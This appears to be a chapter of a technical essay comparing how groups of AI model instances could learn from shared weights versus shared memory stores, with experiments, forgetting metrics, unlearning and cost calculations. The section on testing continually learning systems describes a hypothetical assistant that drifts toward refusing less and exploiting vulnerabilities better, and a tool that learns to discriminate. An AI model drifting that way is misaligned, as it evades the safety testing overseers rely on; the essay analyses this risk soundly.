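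Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) can teach such things while still training on the model's own text. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, 2026) use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher has a demonstration in its context, and the student has only the task. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. This method closely resembles Cursor's use of inserted hints when training Composer. In their experiments, SDFT taught new tasks better than supervised fine-tuning, with much less forgetting, and one model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones.

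SDFT still requires a choice about how far to move the student towards the teacher. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that the original method trains the student to match the teacher's behaviour fully, which favours new learning over stability as much as the method allows.

SDPO, a related method in which the teacher sees feedback on the student's attempts, did badly over a longer sequence. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used it to train a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. After the first stage, SDPO scored 56.4% on mathematics, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. By the end, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, barely above the original model's 32.7%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. A version that continually updated the teacher from the student fell to near zero. GRPO finished above the original model in every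 category.

The researchers attribute this to the density of the training signal. SDPO trains on every token, so the student picks up the teacher's formatting habits and errors along with the lesson, and a teacher updated from that student then reinforces those habits and errors. When they trained on a single subject, forgetting was worst on moderately similar tasks, while performance on very similar and very different tasks mostly improved. If the same holds for tools, a model trained to use `guests` would be at particular risk of forgetting how to use the calendar services that still use `attendees`.

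This test shows that training on a model's own outputs isn't enough to prevent forgetting. It was not a failed replication of SDFT, which learns from demonstrations. GRPO's success in the same test seems at odds with the forgetting that Luo and colleagues found, so the choice of tasks probably matters as much as the choice of method.

### Taking a lesson out again

An operator can find and delete a wrong note in a store, but its effects may remain. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns that summaries, knowledge graphs and fine-tuned weights can keep traces of a deleted record. These traces are hard to find once consolidation has obscured where an entry came from.

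The surest way to remove a lesson from weights is to restore a checkpoint from before the model learned it, which also removes everything the model has learned since. With a new version every five hours, a developer who discovers a mistake after a week would lose more than 30 later updates. The developer could repeat the training without the bad examples, but would have to identify them first and still have the rest of the data. Even then, some of the later trajectories would come from versions that had already learned the mistake. A lesson is easier to remove if the developer kept it in its own adapter.

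Unlearning methods try to remove selected knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact, but they are not yet a dependable substitute for rollback. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) states that nobody knows how to reliably remove harmful patterns from weights, although it reports no experiment of its own.

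*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) counts an input as forgotten if the model's predictions in response to it are close to uniform, meaning that every token is about equally likely. Responses that pass this test are almost always gibberish. That may be acceptable for a dangerous request, but a calendar agent needs to replace `attendees` with the right field and keep working. A change in output also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Hou and colleagues describe knowledge that survived a drop in performance and could be recovered.

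### Testing a system that keeps learning

Developers usually freeze a model's weights before they test it, so users get the model that passed. The Oxford essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant that keeps learning from its users. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it, and it gets better at exploiting them. Users who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate reason, so it gradually refuses less. After six months, the original safety report no longer describes the assistant accurately, even though nobody has attacked it. In Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the computer scientist Yejin Choi likewise warns that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that learns after deployment.

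Later training can weaken a model's safety training because both change the same weights. Hou and colleagues cite TRACE, a benchmark on which sequential training eroded models' safety alignment as well as their general ability.

Continual learning could also make AI laws harder to apply. Wilf-Townsend notes that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 use the computing power spent on training to decide which models some of their rules cover. Training compute becomes a poorer guide to a model's abilities if the model gains new ones in use. He also describes an insurance agent whose everyday use of an AI tool unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent may have no way to detect the change, and the original developer, who has the expertise, has lost some control over the model.

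A collective that shares one checkpoint avoids part of this problem. Its operator still releases distinct versions, and a test of one version applies to the weights of every copy. But frequent releases make gradual decline easy to miss. If each five-hour update lowered a success rate by 0.1 percentage points, even a test of 10,000 tasks would be unlikely to detect the change from one version to the next. After a week, the loss would exceed 3 points. The operator should compare each new version with a fixed older version as well as with the previous one.

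The Oxford essay suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state before someone has to test it again. Luo and colleagues' findings imply that the operator should measure that drift by testing the abilities and refusals meant to be preserved, because behaviour on the new training tasks may reveal little about them.

Frozen weights don't guarantee stable behaviour either. The Oxford essay treats retrieval as a lesser problem because an operator can delete a harmful document, but the operator first has to notice the harm. In the October experiment with a growing store, memory first raised the agent's score and later lowered it while the weights stayed fixed, so an early test would have shown only the improvement.

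A live store is in some ways harder to test than a new checkpoint. Its contents can change within a minute, and two copies of the model with identical weights may behave differently because they retrieve different entries. Testers therefore need to record the versions of both the store and the model. An operator can make a tested version of the store read-only, but then new lessons can't be used until the next version has been tested, which loses much of the store's speed advantage.

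## Experiments that compare learning in weights with learning in memory

Most experiments test either weight updates or external memory, comparing a trained model with an untrained one or a system that has a memory store with one that doesn't. A few test both methods on the same tasks. Their results appear to conflict, largely because the researchers tested different kinds of lessons and memory.

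### What a fair comparison needs

Both methods should start from the same model and learn from the same experience, since a difference in either could explain a difference in the results. They should also use the same total amount of computation, which is harder to arrange because they use it at different times. Training takes a lot of computation once and adds almost none to later use, while a long prompt or a search takes some every time an instance works. A study that equalises only the computation used for learning therefore leaves out the main computation that memory requires during use.

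The tests should cover old and future tasks as well as the current one. Suppose a learner goes through K stages and takes the tests for all K stages after each one. Let R(i, j) be its accuracy on the test for stage j after learning stage i, with i = 0 for the model before any learning. Backward transfer measures what later learning did to earlier stages:

BWT = 1/(K − 1) × Σ [R(K, k) − R(k, k)], for k from 1 to K − 1

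A negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer measures how far earlier stages helped with one the learner had not yet reached:

FWT = 1/(K − 1) × Σ [R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k)], for k from 2 to K

For example, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From a Prompt to Repertoires*, used GRPO to train a model on three tasks in turn. Its accuracy on the first task fell from 68.1% just after learning it to 51.2% at the end of training, while its accuracy on the second went from 65.8% to 65.7%. Backward transfer, the average of these two changes, was −8.5 points. Between the start of training and the point just before the model trained on each later task, its accuracy went from 26.2% to 26.4% on the second task and from 33.8% to 29.3% on the third. Forward transfer, the average of those changes, was about −2.2 points.

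### Eight methods on one model

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, from July 2026, uses this approach to compare eight methods, nearly always on the same model, Qwen3-8B.

| Method | How it learns | What it carries to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | A language model reads the results and rewrites the prompt, and the best-scoring version survives | One prompt |
| ACE | A language model edits a playbook of lessons piece by piece | One playbook |
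| SFT | Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | All the weights |
| SDFT | Fine-tuning towards the answers of a teacher, which is the model from the previous stage | All the weights |
| GRPO | Reinforcement learning from scores within a group of attempts | All the weights |
| SDPO | Training on pairs of the model's own better and worse answers | All the weights |
| Cartridges | Training a small component beside a frozen model | The frozen model, which gets a new component at each stage |
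| In-place TTT | Temporary changes to some weights as the model reads each input | The weights without the temporary changes |

The versions of SDFT and SDPO in this study differ from the originals. Here, SDFT pulls the model towards its own earlier behaviour, which makes it more conservative.

GEPA and ACE are also much simpler than a large searchable store. Each puts one text in every context, and that text has to cover every task the model has learned so far. This is like a system prompt that an operator keeps editing, so a store in which an instance looks up only the entries it needs may not fail in the same ways.

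In most of the tests, the methods that train all the weights made a single pass over 500 examples per stage, or about 16 updates. Cartridges and In-place TTT used data from every stage so far, while the others used only data from the newest stage, so the experience was not quite equal across methods.

### Moving between domains

The model first learned to call simulated tools, then to calculate answers from financial reports, then to answer multiple-choice questions in biology. GEPA raised its finance score by almost 40 points, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. ACE followed the same pattern but was slightly more stable. Only SDFT finished at or above the original model's score on all three tasks. The model learned little with Cartridges or In-place TTT.

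Some of the forgetting may be less serious than it looks, because each task requires its own answer format and a correct answer in the wrong format scores zero. For example, a prompt rewritten for biology might tell the model to reply with a single letter. This would ruin the model's finance score even though it could still do the calculations, and an operator could fix it with one line of text.

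### Replacing outdated facts

To test changing facts, the researchers compared copies of Wikipedia from four dates between November 2025 and February 2026. They used 500 changed facts for training in each of the three stages. To measure damage to the rest of the model's knowledge, they used 50 facts that stayed the same throughout. The scores are the share of answers that matched the reference closely enough to count as correct.

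GEPA scored highest on changed facts, at 0.18 in the first stage and 0.24 in the third, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. It had an advantage because the validation set that guided its edits contained changed facts and no unchanged ones. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. SDFT pulls the model towards its earlier behaviour, which helped it keep old skills but didn't help when some of its earlier beliefs had become false. GRPO did best among the methods that train weights, gaining 1.6 points on average and 6.2 in the second stage without a matching loss on unchanged facts.

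Many Wikipedia edits only change formatting, so the researchers then built a version of the test that filtered these out and gave partial credit for partly correct answers. SDFT no longer damaged the model's knowledge of unchanged facts, but it didn't improve its knowledge of changed ones either. GRPO and SDPO both reached about 0.22 on changed facts in the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. Reinforcement learning kept its advantage in updating facts, but the advantage was small and all scores were low.

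None of the eight methods could look up a fact when it received a question. A searchable store would suit this task well. All 1,500 training facts would fit in one of Anthropic's stores, even with a separate file for each, and the subject's name would probably be enough to find the right file.

### Learning a trend too weak to write down

Another test used companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020. The model had to predict whether a company's share price would rise or fall in the 30 days after it filed its report. The model trained on about 500 reports from each year, in chronological order. Before this training, it was right about half the time.

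SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, while Cartridges stayed between 55% and 58% on both past and future years. GEPA and GRPO lost accuracy on future years. ACE improved on past years but not on future ones. GRPO rewarded lucky guesses because share prices often move for reasons that aren't in the report. GEPA filled its prompt with generic advice on financial analysis that did not help with prediction.

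These results are weak evidence that training can find such a trend. Each year had only 50 test reports, and chance alone typically shifts a score on 50 yes-or-no questions by about 7 points. By the end of the run, 2020 was the only future year left to predict. SDFT also stayed at about 50% on past years, including those it had trained on, which is odd if it had learned a lasting pattern. The prompts' failure is easier to believe, because a pattern spread thinly over hundreds of reports is hard to put into words.

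### Chains of actions in an app

The agentic tests took place in working copies of web applications such as Gmail. Each step in a chain depended on the one before it. For example, an agent might have to create a label, rename it and then apply it to a particular email. A program checked the state of the application after each step, and a chain succeeded only if every step did.

The researchers tested ACE on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they fine-tuned an adapter on successful attempts by larger models. On three-step chains, ACE's playbook raised the 32-billion-parameter model's success rate from 32.4% to 46.5%, and fine-tuning raised the smaller model's from zero to 40.0%. Both methods also helped with chains of one, five and ten steps, although the fine-tuned model completed only 6.7% of the ten-step chains.

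The two gains are not directly comparable because both the models and the experience differed. The playbook came from the agent's own attempts at 25 to 30 chains. The researchers held no chains back for testing, so the playbook may have contained solutions to the tasks used to test it. Fine-tuning used 1,360 successful attempts for the three-step chains alone. The playbook apparently needed far less experience, but it could grow to 50,000 tokens, and the agent had to read all of it in every session.

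### Several prompts instead of one

The July study concludes that prompts alone are not enough in most settings. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues repeated its sequence of tools, finance and biology with a method that keeps several prompts, called EFRE (Evolving Functional Repertoires). Each prompt has a history of up to 20 recent examples that it handled successfully. When new examples arrive, a language model revises the prompt f in current use to give f′. The revision has to improve results on both the new examples and a validation set, and it also has to satisfy

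R(f′; H) ≥ (1 − ε) R(f; H)

where R is the score and H is the prompt's history. With ε = 0.1, the revised prompt must keep at least 90% of its old score. If it doesn't, the program tries to fit the lesson into one of the other prompts, and creates a new prompt if none of them can take it. When a question arrives, a language model chooses one prompt for it.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, with backward and forward transfer calculated from the published scores. The costs cover computing time and the text that hosted models generated, but not the text sent to them.

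| Method | Final average | Backward transfer | Forward transfer | Cost of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.9% | −10.7 | −2.0 | $36 |
| SDFT | 58.1% | −1.2 | +1.7 | $81 |
| SDPO | 58.7% | −2.3 | +4.9 | $101 |
| GRPO | 55.6% | −8.5 | −2.2 | $151 |
| GEPA | 40.6% | −12.1 | −0.3 | $24 |
| ACE | 42.1% | −4.3 | +0.1 | $46 |
| EFRE, with Qwen3-8B revising the prompts | 58.8% | −0.6 | +3.2 | $14 |
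| EFRE, with GPT-5.6 Luna revising the prompts | 63.1% | +0.4 | +2.8 | $19 |

The paper emphasises EFRE's 7.5-point lead over GRPO, but OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the prompts for that result, and GRPO had no such help. When Qwen3-8B revised its own prompts, EFRE led GRPO by about 3 points and tied with SDPO. That is still striking for a method that never changes the weights and costs about a seventh as much as SDPO. It suggests that much of the forgetting in the July study came from using one prompt for everything. EFRE also had an advantage over the weight-update methods because it kept old examples and tested each revision against them.

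It is less clear which part of EFRE prevents the forgetting. With ε set to 1, every revision passes the history check, so the method should never create a second prompt. EFRE then lost 2.6 points on earlier tasks during the biology stage, while GEPA, which also evolves a single prompt, lost 11.8. Something other than the history check must explain much of the difference. With ε set to 0, which allows no loss on the saved examples, the model learned less and forgot more than with a tolerance of 10%.

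The model often chose badly among the prompts, even though the collections held only seven when Qwen revised them and 19 when GPT-5.6 Luna did. With the prompts GPT-5.6 Luna revised, picking the best one for each question in hindsight would have raised the gain on biology from 19.5 points to 24.4.

The prompts developed for Qwen3-8B also worked on another model. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 67.1% with them, compared with 69.0% with prompts developed for it and 44.6% without any.

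### When the past is simply in the context

An earlier study found a clear advantage for memory. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *If an LLM Were a Character, Would It Know Its Own Story?*, had models play characters in two dramas: *Hamlet* with the names changed, and a new script written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After each episode, the model answered factual questions about its character, past events and changes in relationships. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters learned about the earlier episodes through its weights or had them in its context. These are its scores out of 100 on *Hamlet*, as judged by another language model:

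| Method | Own character | Past events | Changed relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge editing | 67.3 | 43.7 | 19.2 |
| LoRA adapter | 69.1 | 53.6 | 22.7 |
| Summaries in context | 73.5 | 54.2 | 42.1 |
| Full episodes in context | 74.2 | 58.8 | 43.7 |

Having the full text beat the adapter by about 5 points on past events and by 21 on relationships, which often require combining several episodes. On the new script, it led by 10 and 14 points. Every method tended to do worse as the story went on, and knowledge editing declined most.

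This finding is compatible with the July study because the two tested different things. Questions about what happened in a play are easiest to answer with the text available. Financial calculation is a skill, and GEPA and ACE had to compress 500 examples of it into general instructions. Fan's episodes also stayed in the context unchanged, while GEPA rewrote its only prompt at every stage.

Model size matters too, but these experiments don't show how it affects the comparison. Fan and colleagues found that, with the full episodes of *Hamlet* in context, DeepSeek-R1 scored 58.7 on relationships, while the much smaller Llama scored 43.7. Larger models seem to get more out of the same text. They might also get more out of training, but Fan and colleagues trained only Llama's weights, and the July study trained no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

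The length of the run is probably the most important difference for a collective. A play ends, but the experience of thousands of instances keeps growing until it no longer fits in a context window. The operator then has to search it, summarise it or train on it. *LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that replaying past experience gave agents limited help because much of it was irrelevant and the context window was too short.

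When an agent's recent history fits in its context, keeping it there can be hard to improve on. *Always-On Agents* describes a benchmark of interactive tasks on which agents that kept recent history in context outperformed several systems designed for memory. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna on six tasks from what appears to be the same benchmark, including poker and database exploration. On a scale where 0 is a reference level and 100 is the upper reference, it averaged 22.2 with plain history. Writing lessons down lowered the average to 9.7 with an ACE playbook and raised it to 36.3 with EFRE. The comparison included no method that trains weights.

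### What a model can infer from what it has learned

The large gap on relationships in Fan's study may reflect a general weakness of fine-tuning. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in its context or through fine-tuning. They then tested it on conclusions that followed from those facts but were not in the data.

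One dataset described fictional celebrities. For those used in the test, the training text always gave the name before the description. The test showed the model only a description and asked it to choose the right name from four. With the whole dataset in context, the model was nearly always right. After fine-tuning, it was nearly always wrong, far worse than guessing, because it tended to choose names that had appeared as the correct completion elsewhere in training.

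The loss function helps explain this failure. Training on "A is B" makes B more likely after A, but the loss doesn't require A to become more likely after B. When the sentence is in the context, the model can attend to both A and B while it processes the question.

The advantage of context was smaller in other tests:

- For simple comparisons between nonsense words, such as inferring that glon are less dangerous than femp from the reverse statement, context was better by a smaller margin.
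- Fine-tuning produced some correct syllogisms, possibly because word associations alone can lead to the right answer. Learning in context did much better.
- In a set of 2,200 short documents about 110 invented categories, context was moderately better overall. Fine-tuning got some reversals right, perhaps because related facts in other documents offered another route to the answer. Both methods struggled with categories for which the documents gave only the parent category.
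- In early tests with an invented procedure resembling the rules for derivatives, context again did better, especially when there were few examples.

Lampinen and colleagues closed most of these gaps by using context to prepare the training data. A language model read the facts and wrote paraphrases, reversals and further conclusions, some linking several documents. Fine-tuning on the expanded data matched or beat learning in context in many tests. The extra text contained no new information about the invented world, but it stated explicitly what the original text only implied.

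For the calendar service, such text could include the fact that an event created by an old script has no participants because the script used `attendees`. This follows from the note about `guests` but isn't written in it.

The study tested only one model, from 2024, and the nonsense words may have made learning in context harder. Long contexts also caused interference, so the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in context for their largest datasets.

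### Lessons nobody knew they would need

*Latent learning* (2025) is named after experiments in which rats exploring a maze seemed to learn things that were irrelevant to their current goals but proved useful later. It argues that learning in weights may stay tied to the task or format in which an experience occurred, whereas episodic memory, which stores individual experiences, allows them to be used more flexibly.

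Retrieval can help here because it brings the original experience back into the context when a new question arrives. Suppose an instance is creating a calendar event and sees that the service stores every time in UTC. The user is in London in winter, so the detail makes no difference, and training that rewards a correct event does little to teach it to the model. A log of the session still records the detail, so an instance working for someone in Tokyo can retrieve and use it months later.

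The paper links this to the theory of complementary learning systems, in which the hippocampus quickly stores individual episodes and the neocortex slowly learns general patterns. The theory suggests a reason for a collective to keep some raw trajectories even after training on them. But they help only if the collective can find the right one. A log entry about a meeting in London may look nothing like a request from Tokyo, and a consolidated note about the `guests` field would probably have dropped the time zone.

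### Two experiments with several learners

All of these comparisons involve a single learner. Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared ways for several learners to share, using simulated hunters that chased prey on a grid. Each hunter learned a table of values, Q, that estimated the long-term reward of each action in each situation. It shared one of three things with the others:

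- Observations: one hunter reported what it could see, and another used the report if it saw no prey itself.
- Episodes: a hunter that caught its prey sent the whole sequence of observations, actions and rewards to another hunter, which replayed the sequence to update its own table.
- Policies: the hunters used one common table, or averaged their separate tables at intervals.

Tan found that two hunters learned faster when they shared either episodes or policies than when they worked alone, but all the pairs eventually performed equally well. The difference between the two forms of sharing was inconclusive. Hunters that received episodes from an expert learned fastest, so the quality of the experience mattered more than its form. Sharing observations could improve the final result, because a hunter could act on prey outside its own field of view. But when both hunters could see only a very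 short distance, the shared observations slowed their training.

Only similar agents could share policies, but agents with different senses could learn from one another's episodes if they could interpret them. Sending policies also took more communication when the table was large or the exchanges were frequent. Both points still apply to sharing weights and trajectories. However, Tan's hunters used the episodes they received to update their tables and did not consult a store while hunting, so sharing episodes was closer to pooling trajectories for a weight update.

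In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook (2024) studied learners that followed one another instead of working at the same time. Each generation could watch the previous one and also explore for itself. In one model, agents learned in context over a series of episodes, while in the other, each generation trained its own weights from scratch. According to The Decoder's *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, agents that built on earlier generations beat agents that learned over a single lifetime with the same total experience. One task was to find a short route between cities while seeing only a small part of the map.

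Cook compares accumulation in context to the growth of knowledge, and accumulation in weights to the growth of skill. The balance between copying and exploring mattered in both models. In the in-context model, teachers that were too reliable or too unreliable during training hindered later accumulation. A collective could face the same problem if its store became so dependable that instances stopped looking for better methods.

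Starting each generation with fresh weights helped agents avoid biases from early learning. Language model developers normally continue training from the latest checkpoint, so a new version loses this benefit but inherits all the old version's skills without having to relearn them by watching.

### Which lessons each channel has carried

| Kind of lesson | Shared weights | Text in the context or a store |
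|---|---|---|
| Events in a particular history | Partly: an adapter scored 53.6 on events in *Hamlet* | Better: 58.8 with the full episodes in context |
| Conclusions that combine or reverse known facts | Poorly from the bare facts, well after a model writes out the conclusions for training | Well, if the facts are in the context |
| Facts that have changed | Small gains with GRPO | Larger gains with one evolving prompt, but with damage to other answers; the eight-method study did not test a searchable store |
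| Skill in a new domain | Yes, with SDFT, SDPO and GRPO | Yes, with several prompts; one prompt lost most of its gains |
| Procedures in an application | Yes, from over a thousand successful attempts | Yes, from about 30 chains of tasks, but without a separate test set |
| A weak trend across many examples | Possibly, with SDFT and Cartridges | No, with GEPA or ACE |
| Physical skill | Yes, in fleets of up to 96 robots | No direct comparison |
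| Details that seemed irrelevant at the time | Often lost, because learning stays tied to the original task | Available if the original record survives and a search finds it |

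## Which channel scales better as the collective grows

Nearly all of these experiments had a single learner, so they don't show what changes when thousands of instances share what they learn. As a collective grows, the compute for a weight update is spread over more instances, but each instance must still process every entry it reads from a store. A large collective therefore has more reason to retrain than a small one, though only for lessons that come up often and stay true long enough.

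### What each extra instance adds to the bill

A developer trains and tests a checkpoint once, so a $100,000 update costs $1,000 per instance for a collective of 100 and $10 for one of 10,000. Loading the new weights takes more work as the collective grows, but within a data centre that work is minor. More instances also fill a training batch sooner, and once they supply more trajectories than the batch needs, the developer can train on a sample. A regression does more harm in a larger collective because it reaches every instance, which justifies more testing before each release.

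Writing an entry to a shared store takes a little work once, and all the instances can then use it. But each instance has to read from the store again at every query, so 10,000 instances do 100 times as much reading in total as 100 instances do.

Entries also arrive roughly in proportion to N. Merging can slow this growth if instances keep learning the same things. Suppose every task teaches one lesson, and the i-th most common lesson turns up with probability pᵢ = c/iˢ. After E tasks, the store has probably received lesson i if Epᵢ is at least 1, so the number of different lessons is about

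K ≈ (cE)^(1/s)

With s = 2, a collective 100 times as large writes 100 times as many entries in a week but learns only about ten times as many different lessons. A store that merged every duplicate would grow tenfold instead of a hundredfold. The work of merging still grows in proportion to N, because a program has to compare each new entry with existing ones. Merging also saves little space on facts about individual users, which hardly repeat.

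A bigger store takes more resources to run, but it can also be more useful. Kim and colleagues' agents kept improving at household tasks as their repository grew, although near-identical entries make the right one harder to choose. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* uses the same kind of power-law distribution, with exponent s, to calculate how large a store needs to be. If the store holds the K most common lessons, the share of queries that need a missing lesson falls as K^−(s−1). Doubling the store halves the misses when s = 2, but when s = 1.2 the store must be 32 times as large to halve them.

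### When an update pays for itself

The October paper gives the average cost of a memory over n uses as

average cost = (C_build + C_maint(n)) / n + C_query

Here C_build is the cost of creating the memory, C_maint(n) is the upkeep over those n uses, and C_query is the extra cost of each use. A lesson in the weights costs a lot to build but takes up no room in the context, so its C_query is close to zero. An entry in a store is cheap to build and costs something every time. If both work equally well and neither needs upkeep, training breaks even after

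n = (extra cost of building) / (saving per query)

Suppose an update costs $100,000 more than writing the same lessons into a store, and saves each query from reading 2,000 tokens. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.1 Terra at $1 per million input tokens, so reading those tokens costs $0.002 per query and the update breaks even after 50 million queries. If each instance handles 1,000 queries a day, the extra reading costs $20,000 a day across 10,000 instances, and the update breaks even in five days, compared with $200 a day and 500 days for 100 instances.

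Caching changes this a lot because providers charge much less for text they have recently processed. The table adds two more of OpenAI's models and the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. It assumes 10,000 instances and keeps the cost of the update at $100,000, although retraining a larger model would cost more.

| Model | Price per million tokens, new text | Price per million tokens, cached text | Days to break even, new text | Days to break even, cached text |
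|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | 50 | 500 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $0.05 | 5 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | 0.6 | 25 |

The cached price applies when a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, as it does when every instance loads the same playbook at the start of its context. Retrieved entries differ from task to task, so they are usually charged at the full price the first time an instance reads them and at the cached price when it processes them again later in the session. With GPT-6.1 Terra, placing text in the cache for 30 minutes costs $1.25 per million tokens. If an agent makes 50 calls in that time with the same 2,000 tokens in its context, those tokens cost about $0.0074 in total, less than four times the price of reading them once.

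Searching can cost more than reading. OpenAI charges $2.50 per 1,000 calls to its file search tool, or $0.0025 a search. Adding that to the $0.002 for new text would shorten the break-even time from five days to just over two. An operator with its own index would pay far less per search. A developer that runs its own model also pays less than these list prices for reading, so its updates take longer to break even.

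OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users, so new customers' copies can learn from one another only through shared external memory, unless the customers switch to a model they can train. Existing users can still fine-tune the older GPT-4.1 at $25 per million tokens, so $100,000 would buy 4 billion tokens of training.

The lesson also has to stay true until the update has paid for itself. If it holds for L days, each instance makes q queries a day, and each query saves c dollars, then an update costing C dollars is worthwhile only if

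N > C / (qcL)

At GPT-6.1 Terra's price for new text, a lesson that lasts 30 days needs about 1,700 instances, and one that lasts a week needs about 7,100.

All of this assumes that every query needs the 2,000 tokens. Suppose the note about `guests` is 200 tokens long and one query in 1,000 retrieves it. Ten thousand instances together then read it 10,000 times a day, at a total cost of $2 a day. Saving that amount wouldn't justify retraining a model. If an update is already planned, adding the lesson costs very little, and the decision depends more on whether instances often miss the note and whether training on it might damage something else.

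### The scaling relations proposed in October 2026

Error rates change along with costs as experience accumulates. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes a relation for each channel. For a store it is

ε − ε∞ ≈ max(a_E x_E^−α_E, a_B x_B^−α_B, a_R x_R^−α_R, a_U x_U^−α_U)

The left side is the excess error, where ε is the lowest error that a given class of memory methods can reach and ε∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited resources. Each x measures one resource relative to a reference amount:

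- E is the experience gathered so far.
- B is the capacity of the store.
- R is the amount of text an instance may read per query.
- U is the computation spent on writing and maintaining entries.

Each a sets how much error a resource causes at its reference amount, and each α sets how quickly that error falls as the resource grows. Because the formula takes the maximum, the resource causing the most error determines the result. Enlarging the store therefore helps only until another resource, such as the amount an instance can read, becomes the largest source of error.

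The October paper illustrates this with an invented example that adds two terms instead of taking the larger:

excess error = 0.6b^−0.55 + 0.4r^−0.75

Here b is storage and r is reading, both starting at 1, so the excess error starts at 1.0. Increasing storage alone a hundredfold lowers the error to 0.45, while increasing both storage and reading tenfold lowers it to 0.24.

R therefore has to grow as E^(α_E/α_R) to prevent reading from becoming the bottleneck. If experience grows in proportion to N, the collective's total reading grows faster than N, as N^(1 + α_E/α_R). For example, if α_E were a third of α_R, a collective ten times as large would need to read about twice as much per query and more than 20 times as much in total.

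The relation for weights is

ε − ε∞ ≈ max(a_E x_E^−α_E, a_M x_M^−α_M, a_U x_U^−α_U) + I(ρ)

M is the number of parameters available for lessons, and U is now the computation spent on training. There is no reading term, because the model does the same amount of computation per token however much it has learned. The new term I(ρ) is interference, the damage that new lessons do to old ones in the same weights, which depends on the load ratio ρ, a measure of how full those weights are. The paper's invented example is

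I(ρ) = 0.6(ρ/ρ*)² / (1 + (ρ/ρ*)²)

where ρ* is the critical load. Interference adds 0.006 to the error at a tenth of the critical load, 0.3 at the critical load and 0.59 at ten times that load. The store's relation has no such term. If new entries make an old one harder to find, that counts as a shortage of reading or upkeep.

In both channels, the capacity needed for a given performance grows as E^ν. The exponent ν is about 1 for independent facts and lower when lessons share rules or skills. A collective that mostly learns facts about its customers would need capacity in proportion to its experience, while one that learns a trade would need much less. For weights, the required capacity is also inversely proportional to ρ*, so a less destructive training method can reduce the number of parameters needed.

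A memory that must answer n independent yes-or-no questions with an average error of at most δ provably needs at least n(1 − H(δ)) bits, where H is the entropy function used earlier to calculate the information in a pass mark. At a 10% error rate, the minimum is about 0.53 bits per fact, whether the facts are in an external store or in weights.

Experiments support several of the other terms separately:

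- Storage and reading work together. On LongMemEval, a test of memory for long chats, raising the reading limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens increased accuracy from 35% to 44% when the store kept the full history.
- More memory parameters help, with diminishing returns. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, going from 1 million to 64 million memory values raised accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 13.7% to 20.8%, but the last fourfold increase added only 0.6 points. The model trained with these values from the start, so this doesn't show how well they absorb lessons after deployment.
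- Overloading a trained memory hurts, and more training can compensate. Eight memory vectors recalled four pairs of items perfectly after one training step, but accuracy was only 32.6% with 96 pairs. Five steps raised that to 88.4%.

The combined relations are hypotheses. The paper doesn't fit the exponents of the store's relation to data, and its graphs of joint scaling come from chosen functions. Its clearest untested prediction concerns interference. As load increases, error plotted against ρ should follow nearly the same curve for weights of different sizes. None of the evidence comes from varying the number of instances, so applying the relations to a collective assumes that experience pooled from many instances is worth as much as the same amount from one.

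### Stores, weights or both

Some people expect better stores to make weight updates unnecessary between major model releases. Their argument has four premises:

1. What an agent lacks on a particular job is mostly information about that job. It can keep short notes permanently in its context and open longer documentation when needed.
2. Stores have disappointed mainly because models are bad at judging what a fresh instance won't know and how it will react to a note.
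3. Developers can train this skill. One instance writes notes, another works with them, and the reward depends on how well the second one does, with a penalty for long notes.
4. General ability improves with each new model, which can inherit the old model's notes and compress them.

The premise about note-writing fits the Pokémon comparison, in which a newer model kept far fewer files, and better ones. But the argument works better for one agent than for a collective. Suppose an agent has room for 500,000 tokens of permanent notes and adds 1,000 tokens after each of ten tasks a day. The space would last 50 days, about the time between recent model releases. If 10,000 instances shared that space and each wrote at the same rate, they would fill it in about seven minutes. Nearly all their notes would have to go into documentation that instances search, which brings back the problems of retrieval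 and pollution.

Supporters of this view also object that a day's work is too little data to train on. That is reasonable for one user with ten tasks a day, but 10,000 instances working at that rate complete 100,000. The argument also leaves out tacit skills, which can't be put into words even with better note-writing.

The opposite forecast is that models will soon learn in their weights during use, and that this will matter more than any external memory. A model has a vast memory in its weights and a large one in its context, but normally nothing passes from the context to the weights. Notes lose detail each time a model summarises them, and searches miss relevant ones. In-context learning may also be limited to recombining concepts the model already has, while training can build new ones. Some recent designs change weights as the model reads. Titans, from researchers at Google, updates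 a small memory network when its input is hard to predict, and its successor Hope lets different layers change at different speeds. If such methods work in the largest models, they could carry what a model learns in context into its weights.

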